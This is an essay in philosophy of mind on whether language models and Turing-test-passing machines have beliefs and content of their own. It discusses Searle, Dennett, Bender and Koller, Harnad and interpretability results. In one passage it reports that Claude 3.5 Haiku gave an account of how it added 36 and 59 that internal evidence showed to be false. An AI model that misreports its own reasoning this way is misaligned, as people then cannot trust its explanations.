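Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to achieve its goals. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, says we take the "intentional stance" towards a chess computer when we predict its next move from what it is trying to do and what it can tell about the position. He holds that if such predictions work well enough across many situations, there is no further question of whether the computer *really* has beliefs.

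Michael Dummett reached a related conclusion about language in the 1970s. He argued that a theory of meaning describes what a speaker can do and isn't a hypothesis about the mechanism behind that ability. On his view, if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could say it knew the language as rightly as we say so of a person, however different its internal workings were. Dummett was writing about mastering a language, not about belief in general, but the robot he imagined would do very well in a Turing test.

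If either of them is right, passing a sufficiently demanding test might guarantee that a machine has beliefs or knows a language. It wouldn't follow that the machine contains representations, because the content would belong to the machine as a whole, and its parts wouldn't need any of their own. The graphs of features would explain how the machine converses but would have no bearing on whether it means anything.

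Interpretationism seems to imply that Block's lookup table would have beliefs, if the table could exist. Interpretationists can reply that no real machine works like that, and Shieber's arithmetic supports them. But some judges took ELIZA, a real program, for a person in short conversations. Interpretationists would have to say that those judges hadn't seen enough of its behaviour.

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) gives a different reason not to rely on behaviour. He responds to Microsoft researchers who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we have background reasons to think the child is doing what an adult does, because their brains are similar and share an evolutionary history. To a lesser degree, the same is true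 of a crow that bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle. We have no such reasons for a language model trained on much of the internet. Grzankowski accepts that a machine could be intelligent in its own way, but thinks we have to look inside to find out.

### Starting from what the machine can do

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that some machines have minds, without claiming that having a mind is only a matter of behaviour. They think anyone can observe that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and says that it is Paris. They then argue that such abilities are connected, since something that answers questions generally knows the answers, and something that knows things has beliefs. They conclude from these connections that ChatGPT is a "complete linguistic and cognitive agent".

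Critics usually reply that the model lacks something minds need, such as internal representations. Cappelen and Dever consider a puzzle about how many results are possible when four people run a race and exactly two of them tie. Claude correctly answers 36. A person would work out that there are six ways to choose the tied pair and six orders for the pair and the other two runners, then multiply. But if Claude gives only the number, a critic can say that it took no such steps, because inside it there is only arithmetic on long lists of numbers.

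Cappelen and Dever could have pointed to results like the Dallas experiment, but they argue that a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a full set of grammatical rules but who normally builds sentences from memorised scraps and shortcuts. Now and then the speaker's brain uses the rules to check and correct the shortcuts. They say that this person follows the rules even when speaking from shortcuts, and that this would still be true if the rules were outside the head, held by a helpful linguist or the wider community. A model's reasoning could likewise depend on things that no scan of its activations would reveal.

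The sum of 36 and 59 is an awkward case for this argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from the writing of people who carry the 1, and their practice shaped its shortcuts, so by analogy with the speaker, it too might count as carrying the 1. But when it said it had done so, it was making a claim about how it reached that particular answer, and the graph is good evidence that the claim was false. Cappelen and Dever allow for this, since they say we should assume a model has reasoned unless we have evidence against it, and that the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. The model's internal states therefore matter, because evidence about them can overturn the assumption.

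The argument that findings about internal states aren't sufficient is more persuasive. Suppose a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle. Nobody would conclude that you were thinking about Argentina. Similarly, a researcher who looks at what activates part of a network and says "that's a dog's snout" has supplied the content themselves. The Texas label has stronger support, because it led to a correct prediction of what would happen when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones. But the experiment can't establish whether the features are about the state of Texas or only about how people use the word.

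The other candidate is intrinsic intentionality. The objection is that a model's states have only the content they derive from our languages, while human thoughts have content of their own. Cappelen and Dever answer that much human thought also derives its content from elsewhere. When Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours, her thought is about quarks because she learned the word from people who already used it that way. Even her perceptions get their content from the way evolution shaped her senses. If Alex can still have beliefs, derived content shouldn't prevent ChatGPT from having them too.

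This reply conflates the two meanings of "intrinsic". Evolution is part of Alex's history, but it doesn't interpret her. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that Searle made the same point about his own use of the term, but answer that they see no principled way to draw his distinction so that it separates people from language models.

The quark example makes that line harder to defend, because Alex relies on other speakers and we still count the thought as hers. The Texas features raise the question for machines more sharply than SHRDLU did. Winograd chose `:B4` as the name of a pyramid, but no programmer chose any features to stand for Texas. They formed during training, and Anthropic's researchers had to discover them.

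## The Chinese room and the vending machine: whether content can be a machine's own

Nobody decided what the features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku would represent. But someone with enough time could do all of the model's arithmetic by hand without learning that any of it concerned Texas. The American philosopher John Searle based his Chinese room argument on a similar case. If he is right, a machine can pass a Turing test without any content of its own, whether its states came from programmers or from training.

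### Inside the room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

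To test the idea, Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first. A third batch comes with rules that tell him which symbols to pass back. He can follow all these rules by looking at the symbols' shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes back answers, but he knows none of this. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

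The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about them equally well. He knows that the English stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, but the Chinese ones are only squiggles to him. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

He later put the general argument into premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly like this:

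1. Programs are purely formal. They deal with the shapes and arrangement of symbols, or *syntax*.
2. Human minds have contents, or *semantics*.
3. Syntax by itself is not semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. So a program by itself is not a mind and is not enough to produce one.

The room is Searle's support for the third premise.

Searle says that he himself would pass the Turing test in Chinese by following rules, and he concludes that passing doesn't require understanding. His rules can be of any kind, whereas Block's machine could only look up whole replies. Searle's rules could build and update data structures like those of SHRDLU, which he names as one of his targets. A machine could therefore meet the structure claim, and even contain states that represent things to its makers, and still be a counterexample to the ownership claim.

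Searle's thought experiment can't show that such a program is possible, because he assumes it at the start. He argues only that if a machine passes by running a program, it passes without intrinsic content. In 1980, no machine came close to passing. Now that GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute test, his view implies that the ownership claim is already false in its practical sense, at least for tests that short.

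### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle explains what he thinks the room lacks by comparing three remarks about thirst. The first is "I am thirsty", said by someone who has drunk nothing all day. If this is true, the speaker really has a desire to drink, however anyone describes it, and that desire has *intrinsic* content. The second is someone's remark that their lawn is thirsty. The lawn behaves in some ways *as if* it wanted water, but it wants nothing, so as-if content isn't a kind of content. The third is that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". This is literally true, but the sentence's content is *derived*, because French speakers could have used the same sounds to mean something else.

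All three could come up in a Turing test. The judge's thoughts have intrinsic content. The machine's typed words have derived content, and so does a symbol like SHRDLU's `:B4`. If an engineer says the machine "wants" to fool the judge, Searle would call that as-if, like saying a carburettor knows when to enrich the fuel mixture.

Searle calls content "intrinsic" if it doesn't result from somebody else's uses or attitudes, the same sense as in the ownership claim. Whether such content also depends on a person's surroundings is a separate question.

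### Does the whole system understand?

The most common reply is that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises everything and does all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

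But a person can contain something that has abilities the person lacks. Jack Copeland's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that Searle describes the conversation in too little detail. A judge could ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would reflect the memories and personality written into the program, not Searle's. If running the program produced any understanding, it would belong to someone other than Searle, so he couldn't rule it out by consulting his own mind.

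Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this second understander is that it passes the Turing test, and the adequacy of the test is the point in dispute. That is a fair objection to anyone who infers understanding from the conversation alone, but it doesn't justify Searle's own inference that, because he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the system does.

Levesque also challenges the memorising step, by asking what is in the book. Some books, which he calls Type 2, would teach Chinese to anyone who learned them by heart. For example, a huge manual might tell the reader to translate each message into English, think of a reply and translate it back. This manual doesn't help supporters of AI, because it relies on a reader who already understands English. Searle needs a Type 1 book, which would produce the conversation without teaching the language. But Levesque argues that there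 are no Type 1 books for Chinese. In his Summation Room, the only workable books teach whoever memorises them to add, and he thinks conversation must be harder to fake than sums.

Levesque's adding example supports a claim about ability more than one about content. Someone who memorises his adding rules can add without realising that the marks have anything to do with quantities. Similarly, someone who memorised the Chinese book might be able to converse in Chinese without realising that any of the symbols had to do with hamburgers, which is how Searle describes himself. Levesque may be right that such a person would know how to speak Chinese, but we would still need a reason to say that the symbols meant anything *to* the person or the system.

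### Adding a body or copying a brain

One way to connect the symbols to hamburgers is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that anyone who proposes this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match.

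Jerry Fodor accepted in his 1980 response that running the right program isn't enough to have beliefs, but he thought a computer could have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. A man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection, but that doesn't show that every connection would be wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were. His reply is still good, because most theories of content don't require anyone inside the system to know what its states are about. For example, philosophers who think a signal from a cell in a frog's eye is about flies don't regard it as an objection that no cell in the eye knows anything about flies.

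A different proposal is to simulate every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Chinese answers come out, but Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In his view, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, the simulation copies the pattern of firings without the brain's power to produce thoughts.

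Zenon Pylyshyn responded by imagining surgeons gradually replacing your brain cells with chips with the same inputs and outputs. You would go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, you might at some point stop meaning anything by it. When McDermott gradually turned a program into a table, we could point to what disappeared, the entry for Aunt Bertha's husband, but Searle doesn't say what would disappear here. He thinks it is an empirical question which materials have the brain's causal powers, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

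In David Chalmers's parody of the argument from syntax, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. A program printed on paper does nothing, but a running computer is a physical object with causes and effects, and it can stand in relations to the world that the printout doesn't. Searle's third premise may therefore be true of programs but have little bearing on machines.

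Schweizer's symbol machine provides independent support for the premise, since it computes either "and" or "or" depending on what we take its symbols to mean. If rules for manipulating symbols don't determine what the symbols mean, then any intrinsic content a machine has must come from something besides its program, such as its history or surroundings.

### Bringing the meanings inside

In *How to Pass a Turing Test*, Rapaport (2000) rejects the third premise. He thinks relations among internal symbols can be enough for semantics, a view he calls "syntactic semantics".

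His argument starts from the usual definitions. Syntax concerns how symbols relate to one another, and semantics concerns how symbols relate to the things they mean. Suppose a child learns the word "tree" when someone points to a tree and says its name. Light from the tree produces one pattern of activity in the child's brain, and the sound of the word produces another. The child connects these two patterns, both of which are internal. If we count the first pattern as a symbol too, the link between word and meaning is a link between two symbols, which makes it syntactic.

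Rapaport says a computer can do the same. His research group's program, Cassie, stores what it learns in a network of connected nodes. It builds nodes for the sentences people type to it and for the pictures they show it, and it can then connect the two sets. He argues that neither Cassie nor a person ever has direct access to the tree itself. For example, if you look at a distant light with one eye and then the other, the two images differ slightly, although there is only one light.

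Understanding one set of symbols through another has to stop somewhere. A student might understand a logical formula by translating it into statements about a database, and understand those statements through something else. Rapaport thinks the last set in the chain can be understood only through its own internal relations, by knowing how to work with it. He thinks this is how we understand our own thoughts.

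An anonymous reviewer objected that the brain pattern for a tree can serve as the meaning of the word "tree" only because the pattern is connected to trees, so the meaning still depends on the outside world. Rapaport answers that this connection merely explains where the pattern came from, and that we can ignore it when we explain how the person thinks.

Rapaport may be right about thinking, since Cassie would draw the same conclusions whatever had produced its nodes. But the objection concerns what the thoughts are *about*, which an explanation of how someone moves from one thought to the next can leave out. Putting the meanings inside the machine also adds more symbols whose own meaning is in question. He explains how a machine could use its states without an interpreter, but not why those states would be about trees rather than anything else with the same pattern of relations.

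Rapaport also argues that a native speaker, not the man in the room, should judge whether Chinese is being understood. In *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Munchkins take Dorothy for a witch, and Rapaport says that their standards determine what counts as a witch in their country. He concedes in a footnote that the Munchkins may be poor experts, since the Wizard fooled them too; ELIZA's judges were also fooled.

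### A coin detector goes to Panama

Searle holds that people's thoughts have intrinsic content and that machines lack it. Daniel Dennett argues that people lack it too, using the example of a soft-drink machine from the article on intentionality that he published with Haugeland. Dennett and Haugeland call the machine the "two-bitser", after the slang for a 25-cent coin.

1. When someone inserts a US quarter, the machine goes into a physical state that we can call Q. We might say that Q means "this is a US quarter".
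2. Some worthless metal slugs also put the machine into Q. The laws of physics explain this just as well as they explain its response to quarters. The machine counts as a quarter detector, and not as a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its designers and owners want quarters.
3. Someone moves the machine to Panama. Quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as US quarters, because US mints made them from the same stock. The machine accepts them and earns its keep.
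4. The same physical state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and different coins count as mistakes.

| Coin that puts the machine into Q | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | mistake | correct |
| Slug | mistake | mistake |

Nothing inside the machine has changed, and an engineer who examined it couldn't tell it from one built for Panama, so nothing inside it determines what Q means.

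Dennett then asks what Q means when the first Panamanian coin goes in. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, he says, the machine identifies its first coin correctly. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, though later responses can acquire meaning once somebody decides to use the machine. Adding memory, such as a counter that still includes ten years of American coins, doesn't obviously change this.

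Few philosophers would object so far, because they regard the machine as a tool. The dispute begins when Dennett applies the same reasoning to a man called Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose we take Jones to a planet that has "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist with special equipment could distinguish from horses. When Jones sees one, does he mistakenly think it is a horse, or correctly think it is a schmorse? Believers in intrinsic content say there must be a fact about this, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett says there is no deeper fact about Jones than about the soft-drink machine, and that we can only look for the most useful interpretation.

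In Dennett's argument, evolution plays the role for us that the Pepsi-Cola franchise plays for the vending machine. Our ancestors' brain states spread because of what they helped our ancestors do, and Dennett treats this as a kind of selection for a purpose. Nanay (2006) quotes Dennett's conclusion that human intentionality is "highly derived", in the same way as the intentionality of robots. If so, nothing has intrinsic content, not even Searle's understanding of English.

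### Replies to Dennett

The last step is open to the same objection as Cappelen and Dever's argument about Alex. The franchise holder wants quarter-balboas and uses the machine to get them, but natural selection doesn't want anything and never interprets a brain, so content that comes from it isn't derived in Searle's sense.

Dennett's answer, which Ruth Millikan describes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, is that working out what evolution designed something for is itself a matter of interpretation and always leaves some freedom. Millikan agreed with Dennett about the machine in Panama, but on her theory a brain state's function is a fact about its history, and this disagreement matters more than the example. The frog's signal gives Dennett some support, since philosophers who agree about the frog's evolutionary history still disagree about whether the signal means "food" or "small, dark,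 moving thing".

Searle replies to people who, like Dennett, say that content is all a matter of taking an "intentional stance". He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut a "highly intelligent organ" and says it makes decisions. Nobody, he says, could live as if the gut's decisions were no different from the brain's. If we drop the distinction between real and as-if content, even a falling stone will count as wanting to reach the centre of the earth, and everything in the universe will have a mind.

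This argument is too hasty, because Dennett can reply that physics predicts the stone's fall well without mentioning wants, and that no process of selection gave the stone a purpose. The gut is a harder case for him because evolution did shape it. He would have to say that it differs from the brain only in degree, in how much we gain by describing it in terms of beliefs and goals.

Dennett names Fodor and Fred Dretske among his opponents. Both can accept everything he says about the coin machine and still deny that Jones is like it. On Dretske's view, people's states get their content from natural selection and learning, whereas the machine has only the function its owners give it. Fodor would look at how the causes of Jones's thought depend on one another. Jones, unlike the machine, can be corrected. If a biologist showed him how schmorses differ from horses, he would probably take back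 "that's a horse", which suggests that his thought was about horses all along. The coin machine responds to weight and size, and no further information could lead it to reject a coin it had accepted.

A machine that could pass a probing Turing test would be more like Jones in this respect. If the judge asked how a quarter-balboa differs from a US quarter, the machine could mention the design and the writing. So its states for the two coins would have to differ, unlike the soft-drink machine's. Dennett could still ask what makes those states about coins at all.

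### What follows for a machine that passes

Suppose first that Searle is right that a machine has no intrinsic content if all it does is run a program. If such a machine passed the Turing test, it would show that passing doesn't require content of the machine's own, and its success would be no evidence that it meant anything. Searle's conclusion doesn't cover every possible machine, since he considers brains to be machines and accepts that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

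Searle's later work makes his verdict harder to test because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he came to hold that intrinsic content must be at least potentially conscious. Dennett thinks Searle confuses having meaning with being conscious of it. Asking the machine whether it understands doesn't help. ChatGPT told the entry's author that it understood English words, then agreed minutes later that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked real comprehension. If a machine used language as well as people do in every context, the understanding Searle says it lacked would make no difference to anything we use language for.

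If Dennett is right that nothing has intrinsic content, the ownership claim is false for the simpler reason that people can hold such conversations without it. The determinacy claim would also be in trouble, because there would be no fact about whether Jones's thought was about a horse or a schmorse, and Jones converses perfectly well. But the machine's states could still have content in the only sense in which anyone's do, including the judge's. Cappelen and Dever reach a similar practical conclusion when they argue that derived content is good enough for belief.

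The remaining possibility is that suitable machines have intrinsic content, as brains do. Rapaport thinks the right internal relations would be enough, and says a computer that passed the test would really think. Fodor's early reply requires causal connections to the world. Dretske's theory requires the right history, so he compared most artificial states to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but comes from the wrong place. But his theory seems to allow content in an artificial system that gets its history by learning.

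On this third view, the ownership claim could be true in its practical sense. Perhaps engineers can build machines that pass demanding tests only by letting them learn, and perhaps learning gives the machines' states content that nobody had to assign. Swampman would still be a counterexample to the claim in its logical sense for anyone who accepts Dretske's theory.

Both thought experiments are compatible with content that depends on a machine's history and surroundings but not on an interpreter. The Chinese room gives a reason to doubt that a program alone can fix what a machine's states are about, and the vending machine's trip to Panama extends that doubt to everything inside the machine. The features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku are plausible candidates for content of this kind, but the model learned mostly from text, and it isn't obvious that learning to predict words can connect a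 feature to Texas rather than to the word "Texas".

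## The octopus on the telegraph cable: whether text can fix what words are about

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think that nobody could learn what a word is about from text alone. They argued for this in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) retells. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has no experience of the things the islanders discuss, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

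### The coconut catapult and the bear

The octopus can manage small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" stands for, but B used to praise A's inventions, so it sends something like "Cool idea, great job!" and A may well be satisfied. But when a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail the Turing test.

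They use the story to predict that a system trained only on text will get stuck when someone needs practical help with a new problem. They also make a separate claim about meaning, that the system has no way to connect "coconut" with coconuts, whatever it types.

The prediction was wrong. If you ask a current language model how to make a coconut catapult throw farther, its answer will include a longer arm or a heavier counterweight, and a warning about the rope. It can also give advice about bears that depends on the species, since people should fight back against a black bear but play dead if a brown bear attacks. Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained purely on text could not complete "three plus five equals", but Claude 3.5 Haiku does harder sums.

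A defender of the story could point out that the octopus had only two people's telegrams to learn from. Current models have been trained on far more text about coconuts, rope and levers than anyone could read in a lifetime, and also on people's ratings of their answers. This defence is fair, but it suggests that the octopus's problem was too little text, not that text is the wrong kind of thing to learn from.

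Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, separates three senses of "understanding": connecting words to the world, responding reliably, and having internal states similar enough to the ones the speaker intended to produce. Bender and Koller expected a system without that connection to the world to become unreliable eventually. Someone can accept that language models now respond usefully and still deny that their internal states are about coconuts.

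A good argument supports that denial. Suppose the islanders had used "coconut" for a different hard, round fruit that played the same part in their lives. The octopus would have received the same signals, so nothing in the signals could make its states about one fruit rather than the other. **Grounding** is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about, and philosophers have proposed several kinds that a text-trained system might have.

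### Borrowing a word

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that, besides containing patterns, a language model's training text consists of words that people have used to talk about things, and that this history may be enough to make the model's words refer to those things too.

They compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell an English sentence with a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Their sentence is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but one about coconuts works as well. Suppose Luke has never heard of coconuts until he reads, on an unreliable website, that they grow underground. If he passes this on to you, he has told you something false about coconuts. He has never seen one and couldn't pick one out, and his only belief about them, apart from trivial ones such as that people call them "coconuts", is wrong. His word still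 refers to coconuts because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to coconuts, whereas the ants didn't get their pattern from anyone.

On this view, a model needs no experience of coconuts, but it does need to belong to a community of speakers. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) starts from a similar idea, that "Paris" is about Paris because of how people have used the name, not because of how a network processes it.

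Mandelkern and Linzen give reasons to think that language models belong to our linguistic community, but they don't claim to have proved it. They note that the models converse in fairly ordinary ways, and they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse this way and asked what coconuts taste like, most people would think he was asking about coconuts. The example is persuasive partly because Izzy is a person, so we already assume that he has thoughts and wants to communicate them. Still, it shows that never having encountered a coconut doesn't by itself prevent someone from referring to coconuts.

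If the account is right, the model's words derive their content the same way anyone's do. "Coconut" means what it does because speakers use it for coconuts, even if nobody reads a particular message. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model *itself* refers to anything, and their account doesn't require any internal state to be about coconuts. ELIZA could type "Tell me more about the coconut", repeating a word it had just received from a competent speaker. Either ELIZA's word refers to coconuts, and a machine can produce meaningful sentences without representing what they are about, or the word's history isn't enough, and we need to know what ELIZA lacks.

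### Whether borrowing takes an intention

One answer is that ELIZA doesn't intend anything by the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make this objection to Mandelkern and Linzen in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed the idea that a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker, provided that each person who receives the name intends to use it for the same thing. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, that person's use of it doesn't refer to the emperor.

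Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but they argue that it must be undemanding, because small children use words successfully without being able to explain what a linguistic community is. They leave open whether language models can have such an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions do more than this. Suppose a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal, when the thing in the window is a baseball bat. Everyone else sees the baseball bat and thinks she means that, but what she said is still false. Her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determined which kind of bat she was talking about. Likewise, "add the coconut" in a recipe could mean the grated flesh or the milk. If a machine produced that sentence without intending either, they would say the sentence had no definite meaning.

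They give several reasons to think that language models can't have even unconscious intentions of this sort. A transformer works on lists of numbers that stand for fragments of text, and the same design can process proteins or brain scans. In their view, it has no information that its numbers stand for language rather than "the brain activity of a fish". It is trained to predict fragments, so any intention it had would be to predict fragments. They also say that "bat" gets the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the sentence is about.

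The point about "bat" is true only where the word enters the network. In later layers, a word's activations also depend on the words before it, so the network can treat "coconut" differently in a sentence about a curry than in one about a catapult. The fact that a transformer could have learned something else is also weak evidence about one that has learned English.

Their definition of an unconscious intention is more favorable to machines than their conclusion is. They say that a speaker has one if an internal representation of what she means explains what she says. For example, a New Yorker who tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University draws on memories of the subway, whereas a language model has stored only which fragments of text occur together. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas help explain why it named Austin as the capital of the state containing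 Dallas. The model comes close to meeting the definition if those features are about Texas, but not if they are only about the word "Texas". So the objection can't settle what a model's states are about, because whether it succeeds depends on what those states are about.

### What training rewards

Philosophers who explain the frog's signal by its function could likewise say that a language model's state is about whatever it helped the model deal with during training. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the problem of connecting a network's lists of numbers to the world. Williams argues that different kinds of training give a model different tasks, and reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion.

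In *pre-training*, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual fragment more probable. Facts about coconuts, for example, matter in this process only through their effect on what people write. Indonesia grows more coconuts than any other country. Suppose the Philippines overtook it but hardly anyone heard. People would go on writing "Indonesia", so a model that predicted "Indonesia" would still do well at its task, even though the statement was now false. Williams makes the same point with an unpublicised change of Poland's capital from Warsaw to Kraków.

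Many models then learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the more helpful or honest one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further training. If the people know who grows the most coconuts, the model will score lower for saying "Indonesia" *because* the answer is false. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers about the world, while a model that has only been pre-trained just has the task of producing likely text.

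On this account, facts about coconuts must help explain why the model's states survived training. If they do, the content would be the model's own in the sense relevant to the ownership claim. The raters interpret the model's answers, not its internal states, much as a teacher marks a pupil's essay without giving the pupil's thoughts their content.

The main difficulty is saying exactly what the training favoured. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, so if they wrongly think that coconuts grow underground, the model will learn to give that answer. Its states might have the function of tracking coconuts, or of tracking what raters think about coconuts, just as the frog's signal might be about food or about small dark moving things. The case that they track coconuts is stronger if raters look up the answers. It is also stronger if the model is trained on tasks where a false belief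 leads to failure whatever anyone thinks.

Another problem is that if a model's states for coconuts formed in pre-training, they formed because they helped to predict text. Williams allows that they might still represent the world as a step towards that goal. For instance, to predict what someone who is bad at geography would write, a model might first work out the right answer and then change it. But it might equally well rely only on patterns in the text.

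### A map of coconuts or a map of the text

To tell these possibilities apart, Williams looks at how a model's states are arranged. Researchers have found many matches between the structure of these states and the structure of the world. Abdou and colleagues, for example, compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with a standard scheme that places colours by how similar they look. The match was modest but too close to be chance. So a model that has never seen a colour might still have a state for "brown" that is nearer to its state for "orange" than to the one for "blue".

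Such matches are easy to find, and some may be coincidences. A more serious worry for language models is that a match with the world may be a by-product of a match with text. What people write about coconuts reflects what coconuts are like, so internal states that match the writing will also match coconuts to some extent, even if the model uses only the match with the writing.

Like other philosophers who explain representation by matching structure, Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match. This raises two questions, and the first is whether the model's later processing responds to the relations between its states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence that it does. When a model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", it added a particular list of numbers to its current state. Adding the same list in other contexts often changed "China" to "Beijing" or "Somalia" to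 "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

The other question is whether the model succeeds because its states match the world. Merullo's result leaves this open, because the added numbers might stand for the relation between a country and its capital or for a relation between two kinds of name. Williams proposes testing cases where the world and the text differ. For example, the word "Australia" often appears with "Sydney", but Australia's capital is Canberra. Researchers could push the model's states towards the arrangement in the world or the one in the text, and see which change improves its performance more.

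The experiment could work for coconuts too. Botanists classify a coconut as a drupe, like a peach, but people often write about it as a nut. If moving the state for "coconut" towards the state for "peach" improved the model's performance more than moving it towards "hazelnut" did, the model's success would seem to depend on what coconuts are like and not just on how people write about them. Improvement would mean more true answers for a model trained on human feedback and better predictions of text for one with only pre-training, because the two models have different tasks.

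A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Williams discusses, partly tested this. They shifted two models' internal states for a city towards or away from the city's real coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped a little. But the researchers didn't compare this with shifting the states towards the patterns in the text. They also judged the answers by their truth, although neither model had been trained on human feedback.

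If a model exploits a match with the world, its states can have content without anyone interpreting them, so the content would be its own. The remaining objection is that the match doesn't determine what the states are about. A structure that matches coconuts would also match any other fruit with the same relations to everything else, including the one the islanders might have called "coconut". To say which fruit the model's states are about, Williams has to appeal to its tasks, and therefore to its training. The structural account therefore depends on the account based on function and has the same difficulties.

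### A pen pal who receives a coconut

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks the way to connect symbols to things is to let the machine deal with the things. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), he arranges possible tests in a hierarchy. T2 is the usual Turing test, which he compares to having a pen pal. He thinks it should last a lifetime if necessary, since fooling people for an evening proves little. T3 is a test for robots, which must converse and also do everything that people can do among real objects. T4 also requires the machine's internal workings to be like ours, and T5 requires it to be physically identical to us.

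Harnad thinks T3 sets the right standard. He asks readers to imagine that nine friends of forty years turn out to be artificial. Three pass only T2 and T3, three also pass T4, and three pass every test. He expects readers to agree that none of them should lose their civil rights, even the three whose insides are nothing like ours. This argument is about having a mind, but he also uses T3 to explain meaning. He says a machine's symbols must be grounded "directly and autonomously" in its causal interactions with the things the symbols are about.

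Harnad adds that even a pen pal may need senses. You could enclose a photograph with your letter and ask about the blue object in it, or post a coconut and ask whether it is still fresh. A computer without sensors could not answer either question. Turing's game allows only typed words, but he suspects that a lifetime of sensible conversation about real things also draws on the abilities we use to see and handle them.

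For short tests, the evidence is against this. LLaMa-3.1 takes in and produces only text, and it passed the Turing test in San Diego when given a persona. A judge could have asked it what it is like to open a coconut, which many people have described in writing. Nobody has tested whether such a model could keep passing for years, as Harnad demands.

Content that came from a robot's own interactions with coconuts would not depend on an interpreter. But as Searle argued, a camera supplies only another signal. It is as hard to say what that signal is about as it was for the frog's. Direct contact also can't be necessary for every word, since people talk about Isaac Newton without having met him, and Luke managed to say something about coconuts.

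### Cameras, robots and tools

As Moore notes, Bender and Koller allow that a model could acquire meaning if it learned to connect words with images. By their own standard, the octopus is a poor comparison for many recent models. GPT-5, which also passed in San Diego, accepts pictures as well as text, so it would not fail if shown Harnad's photograph of a blue object.

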